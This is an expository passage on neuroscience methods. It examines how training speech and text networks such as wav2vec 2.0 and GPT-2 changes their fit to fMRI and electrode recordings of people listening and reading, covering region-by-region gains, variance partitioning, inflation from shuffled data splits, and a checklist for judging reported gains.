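Studies of the networks' abilities give the analogy some support. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from different random seeds and compared them with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. The children mastered simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses. In the same order, 46 of the 48 networks learned to match verbs with their subjects in these three kinds of sentence.

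But the networks improved on all three from the start of training, at different speeds. They also relied partly on the shortcut of matching the verb to the nearest noun, and did no better than chance in relative clauses where this gave the wrong answer.

Orhan and colleagues found a similar order in wav2vec 2.0. They tested whether distances between activations reflected known relationships, such as how similarly a speaker articulates two vowels. Phoneme structure emerged first, then a weak representation of word meaning, and finally sentence structure. The network needed about a billion words of speech, including repetitions, to develop its phoneme structure, while a child hears about 10 million words in the first year.

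Children also become more efficient learners as they grow, which language models do not seem to do. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In its model, the log-odds that a child says a given word increase with κ log(t), where t is the child's age and κ measures acceleration. If κ is 1, doubling the child's age doubles the odds. The estimates of κ for children were between 10.6 and 13.3, and at a κ of 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 2,000.

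κ was around 1 for GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children. Children's memory and processing speed improve with age, and they use the words they know to learn new ones, so giving a model more training is a poor approximation of a child growing older.

A model can also match the brain closely without learning as children do. GPT-2 reaches nearly its full brain score for reading after training on 100 million words, but *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) concludes that models trained on that much text or less do not consistently reach human accuracy on any test of grammar. Children process syntax much like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

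Researchers could test the analogy more directly by computing the training gain at many checkpoints for each age group. If a network first learns what young children's brains represent and later what older people's brains represent, the gain should level off earlier in training for young children. Noisier recordings would lower the whole curve and make it harder to measure, but they should not change where it levels off.

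## Which brain regions gain the most

Training raises wav2vec 2.0's raw brain score most in Heschl's gyrus, the site of the primary auditory cortex, but the untrained network already scores well there. As a percentage of the untrained score, the gain is largest in the superior temporal sulcus (STS). Text models gain most in areas of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes, several of which seem to process words in context.

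### One set of scores, several rankings

Millet and colleagues published scores for five regions in English speakers who listened to the Narratives stories. The table compares their untrained wav2vec 2.0 with the copy trained on English speech.

| Region | R, untrained | R, trained | Gain (ΔR) | Gain as % of untrained score | Gain in points of the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heschl's gyrus | 0.192 | 0.214 | 0.022 | 11% | 7.5 |
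| STG | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.018 | 25% | 8.3 |
| STS | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 43% | 9.5 |
| IFG | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 42% | 6.9 |
| Motor cortex | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 18% | 1.9 |

Heschl's gyrus has the largest raw gain, but it also has the clearest signal. Its noise ceiling averages 0.287, compared with 0.196 in the STS and 0.149 in the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG). If a network improves equally in two regions relative to their noise ceilings, the raw gain will be smaller in the noisier one.

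The percentage gain avoids this problem, because noise lowers the trained and untrained scores in the same proportion. The STS gains the most by this measure, but the IFG is close enough that rounding could reverse their order. The published scores have only three decimal places, so the IFG's true gain could be from 37% to 47%. A percentage gain can also be large where the match is poor, as in the IFG, where the network reaches only 23% of the ceiling even after training.

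The last column corrects for noise and still reflects the size of the improvement. The gain is again largest in the STS, but only by about one point over the superior temporal gyrus (STG), and the paper gives no standard errors for these gains. The ceilings are probably too low because they come from other listeners' responses. If people differ more in the STS than in Heschl's gyrus, the low ceilings exaggerate the STS's advantage over Heschl's gyrus.

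Heschl's gyrus ranks first again if the gain is measured as a share of the gap between the untrained network and the ceiling. The untrained network already reaches 66.9% of the ceiling there, and training closes 23% of the remaining 33.1 points. In the STS, training closes 12% of the remaining 78.2 points.

The percentage gain is the best measure of where the match depends most on training. It is almost four times as large in the STS and IFG as in Heschl's gyrus.

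### Why the ceiling figures are averages over voxels

Millet and colleagues divided each voxel's score by that voxel's own ceiling, then averaged the results. Their published percentages therefore differ from a region's average score divided by its average ceiling. For the trained network in the STG, the paper reports 40.3%, while dividing the averages (0.089 / 0.181) gives 49%.

An invented example with two voxels shows how the results can differ:

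| | Score | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Voxel 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.20 | 40% |

The average of the two shares is 40%, but dividing the average score by the average ceiling gives 50%. The second method gives more weight to voxels with high ceilings, so it produces a higher figure when the network does relatively well there, as wav2vec 2.0 evidently does in the STG.

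Dividing the averages instead would reverse the order of the two regions, giving a gain of 9.9 points in the STG and 9.7 in the STS.

### General sound, speech and the native language

Across all 412 listeners, the untrained network reached 67% of the native-language network's score in the STG and STS, and the network trained on non-speech sounds reached 87%. About 60% of the gain in these regions (20 of 33 percentage points) therefore did not require training on speech. Among the Narratives listeners, the untrained network reached 80% of the native-language network's score in the STG and 70% in the STS, so training may have mattered more for the people who heard *The Little Prince*.

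The Narratives figures also show how much each kind of training added in each region, in points of the noise ceiling.

| Region | Non-speech sounds over untrained | Foreign speech over non-speech sounds | Native speech over foreign speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heschl's gyrus | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| STG | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| STS | 5.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| IFG | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Motor cortex | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

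Training on non-speech sounds produced 54% to 58% of the gain in the three temporal regions, 45% in the IFG and none in the motor cortex. The advantage of native over foreign speech was largest in the STS. In Millet and colleagues' map of the whole cortex, the voxels that favoured the native-language network were also mainly in the STS and the middle temporal gyrus just below it. However, the native-language advantage differs by only about one point between regions, and the tables do not show whether these differences are statistically reliable.

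### Why the primary auditory cortex depends less on training

An untrained speech network already passes on changes in loudness and in the balance of frequencies, and the primary auditory cortex responds to both. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* supports this explanation. Shuffling the networks' weights worsened predictions most for response patterns selective for pitch, speech and music, which are most prominent outside the primary auditory cortex.

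The ten networks that the researchers trained themselves take input from a fixed model of the inner ear, which separates frequencies before any learned layer. wav2vec 2.0 has to learn this separation, as do the waveform networks in Ahmed and colleagues' monkey study. That may be why wav2vec 2.0 still gains 0.022 in Heschl's gyrus, more than in any other region in the table.

Areas further along the auditory pathway respond to speech sounds and words, which an untrained network represents less well. When a man and a child both say "sheep", the two recordings differ in pitch, timing and spectrum, and an untrained network largely preserves those differences. A linear regression can predict the same response to both only by using a feature they share. Training makes such features easier to find, because the speaker's voice helps little with wav2vec 2.0's training task.

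Comparisons with other baselines also suggest larger gains beyond primary auditory cortex. In Li and colleagues' electrode recordings, HuBERT predicted responses better than acoustic and phonetic features did in the STG, but not significantly better in Heschl's gyrus. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) reports that training wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT further on brain recordings improved their match to later language regions and hardly changed their match to primary auditory regions. Both networks had already been through ordinary training, so this is not a training gain as defined here, but it suggests that a trained speech network has more left to learn about the later regions.

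### Text models in the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes

A text model receives no sound, so its gain from training cannot come from better analysis of sound. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* maps where training improved the match between three two-layer networks (an LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT) and brain responses in people listening to *The Little Prince*. The 10% of voxels with the largest gain for each network overlapped by 75% across the three, so the location of the gain hardly depended on the architecture.

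These voxels lie along the borders of the STS and IFG, in the angular gyri of the parietal lobe, and in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the upper inner surface of the frontal lobe. Some belong to the default mode network, a set of regions not specific to language. The LSTM, which uses context, also outperformed fixed word vectors in much the same places, so the gain there probably comes at least partly from learning how a word's meaning depends on the words before it.

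Evanson and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in their electrode recordings, where Llama 3.1 gained most in the STG and STS. The two studies may not conflict, because Evanson and colleagues' maps show only the outer side of the brain, so a large gain on the inner surface of the frontal lobe would not appear on them.

Evidence from reading is less direct. Caucheteux and King measured how closely each voxel's brain score followed a network's accuracy at predicting words. For the middle layers, the correlation exceeded 0.85 in the STS, IFG, angular gyrus and fusiform gyrus. The fusiform gyrus helps to process written words, so the result there may not apply to listening. A high correlation also shows that the score rises consistently with accuracy, but not by how much. A voxel whose score rises from 0.010 to 0.012 can have as high a correlation as one whose score rises from 0.01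 to 0.06.

In Liu and colleagues' study of Pythia models, brain scores rose during training in all five left-hemisphere language regions they examined. The gap between their two groups of layers, relative to its variation during training, was about twice as large in the temporal regions as in the frontal ones, but this does not mean that the temporal regions gained more from training.

### Left and right hemispheres

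The left hemisphere is dominant for language in about 90% of healthy people, yet early maps of language models' brain scores were nearly symmetrical. To investigate this discrepancy, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, compared trained and untrained versions of the language models GPT-2 and Qwen1.5, using fMRI recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*. Training raised the scores more in the left hemisphere than in the right. Among trained networks, the left hemisphere's advantage in scores grew with model size, but size made no difference among untrained ones.

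At the start of training, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights predicted responses in the right hemisphere slightly better than those in the left, but by the end it predicted the left better. This reversal is good evidence that what the model learns matches the left hemisphere more closely. A clearer signal on the left could make any gain there look larger, but it could not by itself reverse a right-sided advantage.

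The evidence on individual regions comes from varying model size instead of training. Across 28 trained models, larger ones had higher scores in all seven language regions studied, on both sides of the brain. The left-sided advantage grew with size in every region except the temporal pole and the rear part of Broca's area. Size had its strongest effects in the left angular gyrus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe). These areas resemble those where training helped the LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT most. But larger models also give the regression more inputs, so a map of the effect of size cannot replace a map of the training gain.

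Most of these analyses used the average response of 49 right-handed English speakers. In separate analyses of five people, the asymmetry across the whole brain grew significantly with model size in only three.

In their later study of OLMo-2, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found the reverse pattern in the cerebellum, which lies at the back of the brain below the cortex. Training favoured its right side, the side that contains a language-selective region. The asymmetry in the cortex appeared with several selections of voxels, but not in the Chinese listeners when the selection covered the whole brain. The researchers left following training region by region to future work.

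For speech models, it is less clear whether training improves the match more in one hemisphere than in the other. Millet and colleagues do not separate the hemispheres in their regional tables, and Evanson and colleagues merged them in their maps.

### The results side by side

| Study | Model | Recording and task | Where the effect was largest | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millet and colleagues | Speech | fMRI, listening | Heschl's gyrus (raw gain); STS (percentage gain and points of the ceiling) | Trained minus untrained |
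| Evanson and colleagues | Speech and text | Electrodes, listening | STG and STS | Trained minus untrained |
| *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* | Audio, including speech | fMRI, listening to short sounds | Patterns selective for pitch, speech and music, mainly outside the primary auditory cortex | Trained compared with shuffled |
| *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* | Text | fMRI, listening | Borders of the STS and IFG, angular gyri, dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | Trained minus untrained |
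| Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier | Text | fMRI, listening | Left hemisphere | Trained compared with untrained, by hemisphere |
| Caucheteux and King | Text | fMRI, reading | STS, IFG, fusiform and angular gyri | Correlation between brain score and word prediction |
| Liu and colleagues | Text | fMRI, reading | Temporal regions | Difference between two groups of layers |

The evidence for a large gain from training is strongest in the superior temporal sulcus (STS). This region shows a large gain for both speech and text models, in both fMRI and electrode recordings, and in three studies that subtracted an untrained network's score from the trained network's. For text models, there is also good evidence of large gains in the angular gyrus and medial prefrontal cortex, but most of it comes from people listening to one story.

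### Three maps that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject often contain several coloured brain maps that look alike. One shows the brain score, another the layer that best predicts each voxel, and another the training gain.

A region with a high brain score does not necessarily gain much from training, because the score also depends on the quality of the recording and on what the untrained network already predicts. In the *Little Prince* experiment with text models, the voxels where all three untrained networks scored highest and the voxels where all three gained most from training overlapped by only 18%.

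Millet and colleagues found that the first transformer layers of wav2vec 2.0 best predicted Heschl's gyrus, while deeper layers best predicted the STS and IFG. To average the best layer over listeners, they treated the 19 layers as points on a circle, because noise would pull an ordinary average towards the middle layers in every voxel. The survey of audio networks found a similar gradient in most of the 15 networks that outperformed its hand-built baseline, with middle stages best predicting the primary auditory cortex and deep stages best predicting the areas around it.

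Shuffling the weights removed this gradient, so it depends on training. But the gradient does not show how much each region gains. A deep layer that scores highest by 0.001 gets the same colour as one that scores highest by 0.050. For example, the gradient in wav2vec 2.0 extends into the motor areas, although training adds only 0.002 to the score there.

A map of the difference between Llama 3.1's deep and shallow layers also would not have shown the gain from training, because the deep layer predicted Evanson and colleagues' recordings no better than the shallow layer did.

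Maps of statistical significance can also mislead. Millet and colleagues marked a voxel as specific to the native language if the native-language network scored significantly higher there than the foreign-language one. With 412 listeners, even a very small difference can be significant.

### Region boundaries and missing electrodes

Studies can use the same name for different areas of cortex. Evanson and colleagues include Heschl's gyrus in the STG, while Millet and colleagues report the two separately. If Heschl's gyrus made up a fifth of the combined region, Millet and colleagues' data would show a 20% gain for that region, compared with 25% for the STG alone.

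Averaging can also hide differences within a region. Khalighinejad, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Functional characterization of human Heschl's gyrus in response to natural speech*, recorded from electrodes in eight patients who listened to stories. Tuning to frequency weakened and the representation of phonemes strengthened from the inner rear end of the gyrus to its outer front end. The training gain at the outer end may therefore exceed the average of 11%, but nobody appears to have mapped it at that scale.

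Millet and colleagues' tables cover only five regions. They leave out the angular gyrus, the anterior temporal lobe and the medial prefrontal cortex, so they cannot show whether wav2vec 2.0 gains more in any of these than in the STS.

Electrodes leave larger gaps because their placement depends on each patient's medical needs. Evanson and colleagues also analysed electrodes more than 5 millimetres from the cortex but did not show them on their maps. A blank area on such a map may never have been measured.

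## Testing what the gain consists of

A training gain in the STS or the angular gyrus does not show what information produces it. The trained network may represent the meaning of words, or it may just encode something simpler more accurately, such as sentence length or the narrator's speaking rate. To find out, researchers add the simpler features to the regression and measure how much the network still improves the prediction.

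### Variance partitioning

These analyses replace the correlation R with the share of variance explained, because researchers can add and subtract shares of variance but not correlations. For a set of features A, the share on held-out data is

V(A) = 1 − (squared error when predicting from A) / (squared error when always predicting the training average)

Most papers write V as R², but it is not always the square of the brain score. A prediction that rises and falls with the signal but is much too large has a high correlation and a negative V.

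Variance partitioning needs three regressions: one on the simple features (S), one on the network's activations (N) and one on both together (S+N). Then

unique to the network = V(S+N) − V(S)

shared = V(S) + V(N) − V(S+N)

The shared part is the variance that either set can explain without the other. Dividing it by V(N) gives the fraction of the network's explained variance that the simple features also explain.

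In the joint regression, using one penalty for all weights can leave sentence length almost unused, because it is a single number alongside the 1,600 units of a GPT-2 XL layer. Banded ridge regression solves this by giving each set of features its own penalty, λ. Adding the 1,600 units can also make the joint prediction worse than the prediction from the simple features alone. Feghhi and colleagues therefore used the best-performing combination of feature sets in each voxel.

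### A training gain with and without simple features

The numbers in this example are invented. In one voxel, sentence length and position explain 0.020 of the variance by themselves.

| | V, alone | V, with simple features | Added to simple features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Untrained network | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Training gain | 0.020 | | 0.012 |

The trained network's gain over the untrained one is 0.020 when measured in the usual way, but 0.012 when the regression also includes length and position. The trained network shares 0.016 of the variance with these features, while the untrained network shares 0.008. This difference of 0.008 means that two fifths of the original gain came from encoding length and position better.

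Controlling for simple features can also increase a gain. If a network encodes less information about sentence length as it learns about words, the untrained network shares more variance with the simple features than the trained one does. Subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's score then understates what training added.

Assigning the shared variance to the simple features is a convention, because the regression cannot show whether the voxel responds to sentence length or to something that long sentences tend to have more of, such as people and events.

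### How shuffled splits inflate scores

Variance partitioning gives misleading results if the scores are inflated, and the most common cause of inflation is the way researchers divide the data into training and test sets. Brain signals change slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other whatever the sentences mean. A language model's activations are also similar within a passage. If three sentences of a passage are in the training data and the fourth is in the test data, a regression can therefore easily predict the response to the fourth just from which passage it belongs to.

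With shuffled splits, Feghhi and colleagues' model without words beat GPT-2 XL on the Pereira 2018 sentences. When researchers hold out whole passages instead, the model has no information to predict from and scores zero. With shuffled splits, it also accounted for 57% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained on the eight-word sentences recorded with electrodes. On the short stories, the only one of the three datasets in which people listened, it explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL.

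Shuffling also changes which layers look best. On the Pereira 2018 sentences, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with shuffled splits, whereas the middle layers scored highest with whole passages held out. The two layer profiles correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Shuffling could distort comparisons between networks in the same way, so the inflation may not cancel out when researchers subtract an untrained network's score from a trained network's score.

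*Illusions of alignment*, a study by Hadidi and colleagues first circulated in 2025, identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, including Schrimpf and colleagues' comparison of 43 models, Hosseini and colleagues' work on GPT-2 and AlKhamissi and colleagues' study of SUMA. On the Pereira 2018 sentences, the effects of GPT-2's starting weights and of training on 100 million words therefore need to be retested with whole passages held out.

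Schrimpf and colleagues reported a correlation between models' word prediction and their brain scores. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences or stories, that correlation was no longer significant among models that use context, in any of the three datasets.

In *Open reviews*, Nastase accepts the criticism of these splits but objects to generalising from it. Most of the studies he checked, including Caucheteux and King's, tested on continuous stretches of data. Caucheteux and King also found a link between word prediction and brain scores in about 100 people, whereas the reanalysed datasets have between 5 and 10 participants each and mostly use short, artificial material. Hadidi and colleagues' own survey supports him on the splits, since only one of 28 studies that used other datasets had shuffled them.

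### Simple features in text models

With whole passages held out, Feghhi and colleagues then asked what GPT-2 XL's score on the Pereira 2018 sentences consisted of. They started with sentence length and position and added three more complex sets of features:

- static word vectors, one for each content word whatever its context
- sense vectors, which distinguish a computer mouse from the animal
- vectors for sentence structure, made by averaging GPT-2 XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words

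The table shows the extra variance that GPT-2 XL explained after each step, and the percentage of the variance explained by GPT-2 XL alone that the other features also explained. Alone, GPT-2 XL explained 0.0315 of the variance in the experiment with 384 sentences and 0.0371 in the one with 243.

| Features in the regression | Added by GPT-2 XL, 384 sentences | Covered by the features | Added by GPT-2 XL, 243 sentences | Covered by the features |
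|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 0.0193 | 39% | 0.0144 | 61% |
| And static word vectors | 0.0077 | 81% | 0.0050 | 90% |
| And word senses | 0.0053 | 86% | 0.0040 | 93% |
| And sentence structure | 0.0034 | 90% | 0.0003 | 98% |

The first row matters most for the training gain because an untrained GPT-2 XL added almost nothing to length and position. Nearly all of the 0.0193 and 0.0144 in the two experiments therefore comes from training. Static word vectors account for roughly 60% and 65% of that gain, respectively. The remaining 0.0077 and 0.0050 are the most that processing words in context could contribute, and word senses and sentence structure account for part of that remainder.

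Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to all three datasets, using position, word rate and GloVe's static word vectors.

| Dataset | Task | Simple features | Covered, trained GPT-2 XL | Covered by position and word rate, untrained GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira 2018 | Reading | Position, word rate and GloVe | Over 85% | Over 98% |
| Eight-word sentences (electrodes) | Reading | Position | Over 80% | Over 98% |
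| Short stories | Listening | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% | Over 98% |

Adding the trained network to the simple features significantly improved predictions in about 3% of voxels and 5% of electrodes, but in none of the regions in the short-story data. Adding the untrained network did not improve predictions anywhere. The researchers repeated the trained-network test with three other language models and got similar results.

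Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL predicted the short-story recordings no better than chance when whole stories were held out. The percentage for these recordings is therefore unstable, because it is calculated from a value close to zero. The gains that other studies report on this dataset are also doubtful.

The other two results also have limits. The comparison favours simple features because these datasets contain at most a few hundred sentences, and with so little data a regression estimates a few weights for position much more reliably than 1,600 weights for GPT-2 XL. Word position may also be a proxy for comprehension. In the eight-word sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning, so a count of words will predict that activity. Nastase adds that the analysis covers only voxels chosen because they respond more to sentences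 than to made-up words, and that voxels elsewhere might depend less on position.

Larger collections of data show a similar but weaker pattern. *How well do language models describe the brain?* (Fodor, 2025) reanalysed six fMRI datasets with 74 participants, including audio narratives and written stories. The analysis split the narratives into sentences and estimated one response for each, to limit the influence of slow changes in the signal. Every model matched every dataset better than chance, both with encoding models and with a method that compares patterns of similarity. Large language models usually did better than static word vectors, but the advantage was modest and varied between datasets. Both kinds of model had learned from text, so this comparison shows that context adds little, but it does not measure how much training adds.

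### Simple features in speech models

The most detailed test of this kind for speech is *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025), published in PLOS Computational Biology in October 2026. The study used recordings from 1,268 electrodes in nine epilepsy patients who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. It tested the largest versions of HuBERT and WavLM, which are both self-supervised speech models, and of Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech.

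The researchers compared these networks with six families of features. Three describe the sound: its spectrogram, its patterns of change over time and frequency, and whether anyone is speaking. The other three are the phonemes, each word's grammatical role, and its meaning. To measure meaning, the researchers had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about every word, such as whether it expresses personal values. GPT-4 answered them for the word alone, with the preceding 1.5 seconds of speech, and with the preceding 3 seconds.

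Together, the six families accounted for more than 95% of the variance explained by the networks' earliest layers and more than 75% of that explained by the deepest layers. The remainder grew with layer depth and model size, and was largest in the STG and IFG.

The layers also differed in which features they shared with the brain. HuBERT's first layer captured 90% of the variance that the spectrogram could explain, but this fell to 61% in later layers. For phonemes, the share rose steeply after the first layers and reached about 95% in all three networks. The shares for grammar and meaning rose more slowly and peaked later. Deep layers therefore gain information about words but lose detail about the sound, and no single layer has everything that the auditory and language areas respond to. Adding the six families to each network's best layer raised the average correlation from about 0.07 to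 0.085, whereas adding another layer or a second speech model raised it by 0.006 at most.

To isolate meaning, Shimizu and colleagues first measured how much the answers about meaning explained beyond the other five families. They then added the speech network and measured how much of this contribution it accounted for. In the part of the IFG where meaning contributed most, the networks accounted for a share reliably above zero. The share grew with model size and with the amount of preceding speech the network received, up to 5 seconds for HuBERT and WavLM and 30 seconds for Whisper. Word frequency and predictability did not explain this share.

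An earlier study by Oota and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They used fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same *Moth Radio Hour* stories. For each simple feature, they predicted the network's activations from the feature with ridge regression, subtracted the prediction, and fitted the encoding model to the remainder. The remainder is W − Lθ, where W is the activations, L the feature and θ the ridge regression weights.

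| Model | Early auditory regions, listening | Later language regions, listening |
|---|---|---|
| Speech (wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper) | Substantial match remains | Match falls to chance |
| Text (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) | Almost no match remains | Most of the match remains |

Removing phonological features, such as whether a sound is a vowel, had the largest effect. In wav2vec 2.0, it cut the match with the later language regions by 80% to 100%. Feeding the speech models up to 64 seconds of sound did not change the conclusion.

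Model size could explain much of the disagreement. Oota and colleagues tested small versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, and Shimizu and colleagues found that the semantic part grows with model size. The recordings also differ, and electrodes may pick up a small effect that fMRI misses. Oota and colleagues' method may also remove more than information about sound. One of their "low-level" features records which of 858 pairs of neighbouring phonemes occur, and these pairs are nearly enough to identify many short words. Removing this feature lowered BERT's match with the later language regions by 20% to 40%, although BERT receives only text.

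*Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?* examines what wav2vec 2.0 and GPT-2 have in common. Sixteen patients with electrodes on the cortex listened to 599 separate sentences. The 50 components that the two networks shared most strongly accounted for most of the brain activity that both could predict. Within these components, information about context predicted brain activity better than the spectrogram or static word vectors did.

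This counts against the view that wav2vec 2.0 matches the brain through sound alone. But the study measured context with GPT-2's activations after removing information about individual words, and these activations still contain each word's position in the sentence. The study did not test position separately, and the work on text models shows how much position can explain.

### A few directions carry the match

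Researchers can also search a model's activations directly for the part that predicts brain responses, without starting from a list of features. Paris and Finn (2026) did this in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* for five trained language models and an untrained GPT-2. They used electrode recordings of people listening to a podcast or watching a film, and fMRI recordings of people listening to stories.

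Their method, reduced-rank regression, begins with an ordinary ridge regression from all of a layer's units to all electrodes or voxels. The predicted signals resemble one another, so a few patterns capture most of their variation. The researchers kept the k strongest patterns, found the k combinations of units that produce them, and fitted a new regression to those combinations alone. They increased k to find how many combinations are necessary.

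Full prediction required only 1% to 3% of the dimensions, or about 8 to 23 out of 768 for the smallest GPT-2. Directions fitted to one group of listeners also worked well for a listener left out of the fitting, and partly carried over to other datasets. It generally took hundreds of principal components, which are computed without the brain data, to predict as well.

This matters for Evanson and colleagues' ΔR because the 50 principal components they kept per layer may leave out more predictive information for one network than for the other.

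The low number of directions held for the untrained GPT-2 as well, so it is not a sign of training. The two versions did differ in how many recording sites they predicted significantly:

| Recording | Network | Input vectors | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast, electrodes | Untrained | 350 | 128 | 90 |
| | Trained | 275 | 467 | 541 |
| Film, electrodes | Untrained | 107 | 37 | 51 |
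| | Trained | 103 | 172 | 225 |
| Stories, fMRI voxels | Untrained | 144,979 | 307,353 | 284,196 |
| | Trained | 296,089 | 334,932 | 317,423 |

In the electrode data, random word vectors predicted responses as well as trained ones. Each random layer then made the vectors less distinct, while trained layers improved them. By the last layer, the trained network predicted six times as many sites as the random one in the podcast data. This fits the explanation that untrained text models' scores come from repeated words being identifiable.

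In the fMRI data, by contrast, the untrained middle layer predicted twice as many voxels as the random word vectors, and 92% as many as the trained middle layer. Repeated words cannot explain this, because the random layers blur word identity. Position is a more likely reason, since Hadidi and colleagues note that fMRI responses contain a positional signal in the first 100 seconds of a story, and even an untrained GPT-2 gives each position its own vector. A count of significant sites is a crude measure, though, and the study used only one set of random weights.

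Paris and Finn also tested which properties of words they could recover from the predictive directions. Loudness was easier to recover from these directions than from the same number of principal components, even though the models had received only a transcript. The directions probably contain properties of words that correlate with loudness in speech. A text model can therefore predict a response to sound without representing sound. *Back to the Feature* also uses electrode recordings of people listening to a story to argue that a single score doesn't show which dimensions produce the match.

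### Is a simple feature a confound?

Much of what a model learns in training may be simple features. Critics of brain scores often treat everything that such features explain as uninteresting, which is a mistake when studying the training gain.

Static word vectors such as GloVe are the clearest case, because GloVe learns from text the relations between words that an untrained GPT-2 lacks. If GloVe accounts for most of a trained network's advantage, that advantage is mainly knowledge about individual words, but the network still had to learn it. Speech models likewise have to learn phonemes. HuBERT is not given a list of them, but its deeper layers come to capture nearly all the phonetic information that helps predict brain responses. Shimizu and colleagues describe their result as evidence that speech models "learn and encode" simple features.

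An untrained text model receives length, position and word rate from the transcript and its timings, so these features can raise its score without any learning. A useful analysis would first add the features that come with the stimulus to the regressions for both networks and report the gain that remains. It would then add learned features, such as word vectors or phonemes, to describe what that gain contains. Feghhi and colleagues' data allow this for GPT-2 XL. The speech studies tested only trained networks, so the equivalent calculation for wav2vec 2.0 is still missing.

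The gain from training also remains with better train-test splits. Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages and found that length and position explained 0.0134 of the variance in one experiment and 0.0314 in the other. The untrained GPT-2 XL explained less than this in both experiments, while the trained network explained 0.0315 and 0.0371, so training added at least 0.0181 and 0.0057. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found a gain when they held out whole topics, and Evanson and colleagues found one in listeners when they tested on continuous stretches of the audiobook.

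Another worry is that networks match the brain only because they have so many dimensions that some are bound to fit. Parra found that the match between language models and fMRI responses remained after the number of dimensions was reduced. Paris and Finn's result is also evidence against this, since a few dozen directions are unlikely to work for new listeners by chance.

### What a gain can show

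If a gain survives these controls, the trained network's activations contain more information that is relevant to the brain's response and that a linear regression can read out. Training cannot add information about a sound that is missing from the waveform, but it can rearrange what is there so that a property such as "this is the vowel in *sheep*" becomes a simple weighted sum of units. A gain in a speech model therefore mostly means that the regression can read out the information more easily. Text models can also add information from outside the story, such as the relation between "sheep" and "lamb", which they learn from the training text.

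A gain does not show that the network and the brain perform the same computation. On *The Little Prince*, a trained LSTM and a trained GPT-2 reached almost the same score, although the LSTM carries a summary forward from word to word and GPT-2 accesses all the earlier words at once. At most one of these procedures can be the brain's, and the scores do not show which.

The best score also does not reliably identify the best model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested this with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. The researchers generated artificial judgments from each model in turn and fitted all 20 models to them. The model that had produced the judgments did not always score highest. The flexible linear fit that makes models good predictors also lets the wrong model match the right one's judgments. The study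 used vision and behaviour, but encoding models of speech rely on the same kind of fit.

How the brain learned its representations is just as hard to infer from the match, because Millet and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 model matched cortical responses almost as well after training with phoneme labels as after self-supervised training.

Changing a network deliberately can provide stronger evidence than correlation. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling the same text well. The models became worse at linguistic tasks, particularly those involving meaning and grammar. The paper concludes that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A more cautious reading is that the brain recordings and the tasks depend on some of the same information, so removing it from a network worsens both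 its brain predictions and its task performance. Even on this reading, the part of the activations that predicts brain activity is useful for language and is not just a by-product of position or timing. The experiment also shows that a network can lose much of its match with the brain and still model text well.

### A checklist for a reported gain

1. Did both networks receive the same input, time alignment and test folds, with a separate search for λ? If the study picked the best layer, did it pick it on other data?
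2. Which starting weights did the untrained network have, and how many random draws did the researchers make?
3. Did the test data come from a continuous stretch of the recording, or better, from a different story? *Open reviews* lists stricter tests: words that never occur in the training data, context windows that restart at each fold, and predictions for new listeners.
4. Did the regressions for both networks include the features that come with the stimulus, such as loudness for speech and sentence length for text?
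5. How much does each network add to those features? A percentage covered for the trained network alone does not give the gain, and any percentage is unreliable if the network explains almost no variance to begin with.
6. Which learned features account for the rest? Word vectors or phonemes describe the gain and do not explain it away.
7. Does training on other material, such as non-speech sounds or program code, produce the same gain?
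8. Did the participants listen or read, how many were there, and did the statistical test treat people as the unit?
9. Does the conclusion stay within what a linear prediction can support? A claim about shared information may follow from the gain, but a claim about shared computation or learning needs a further experiment.
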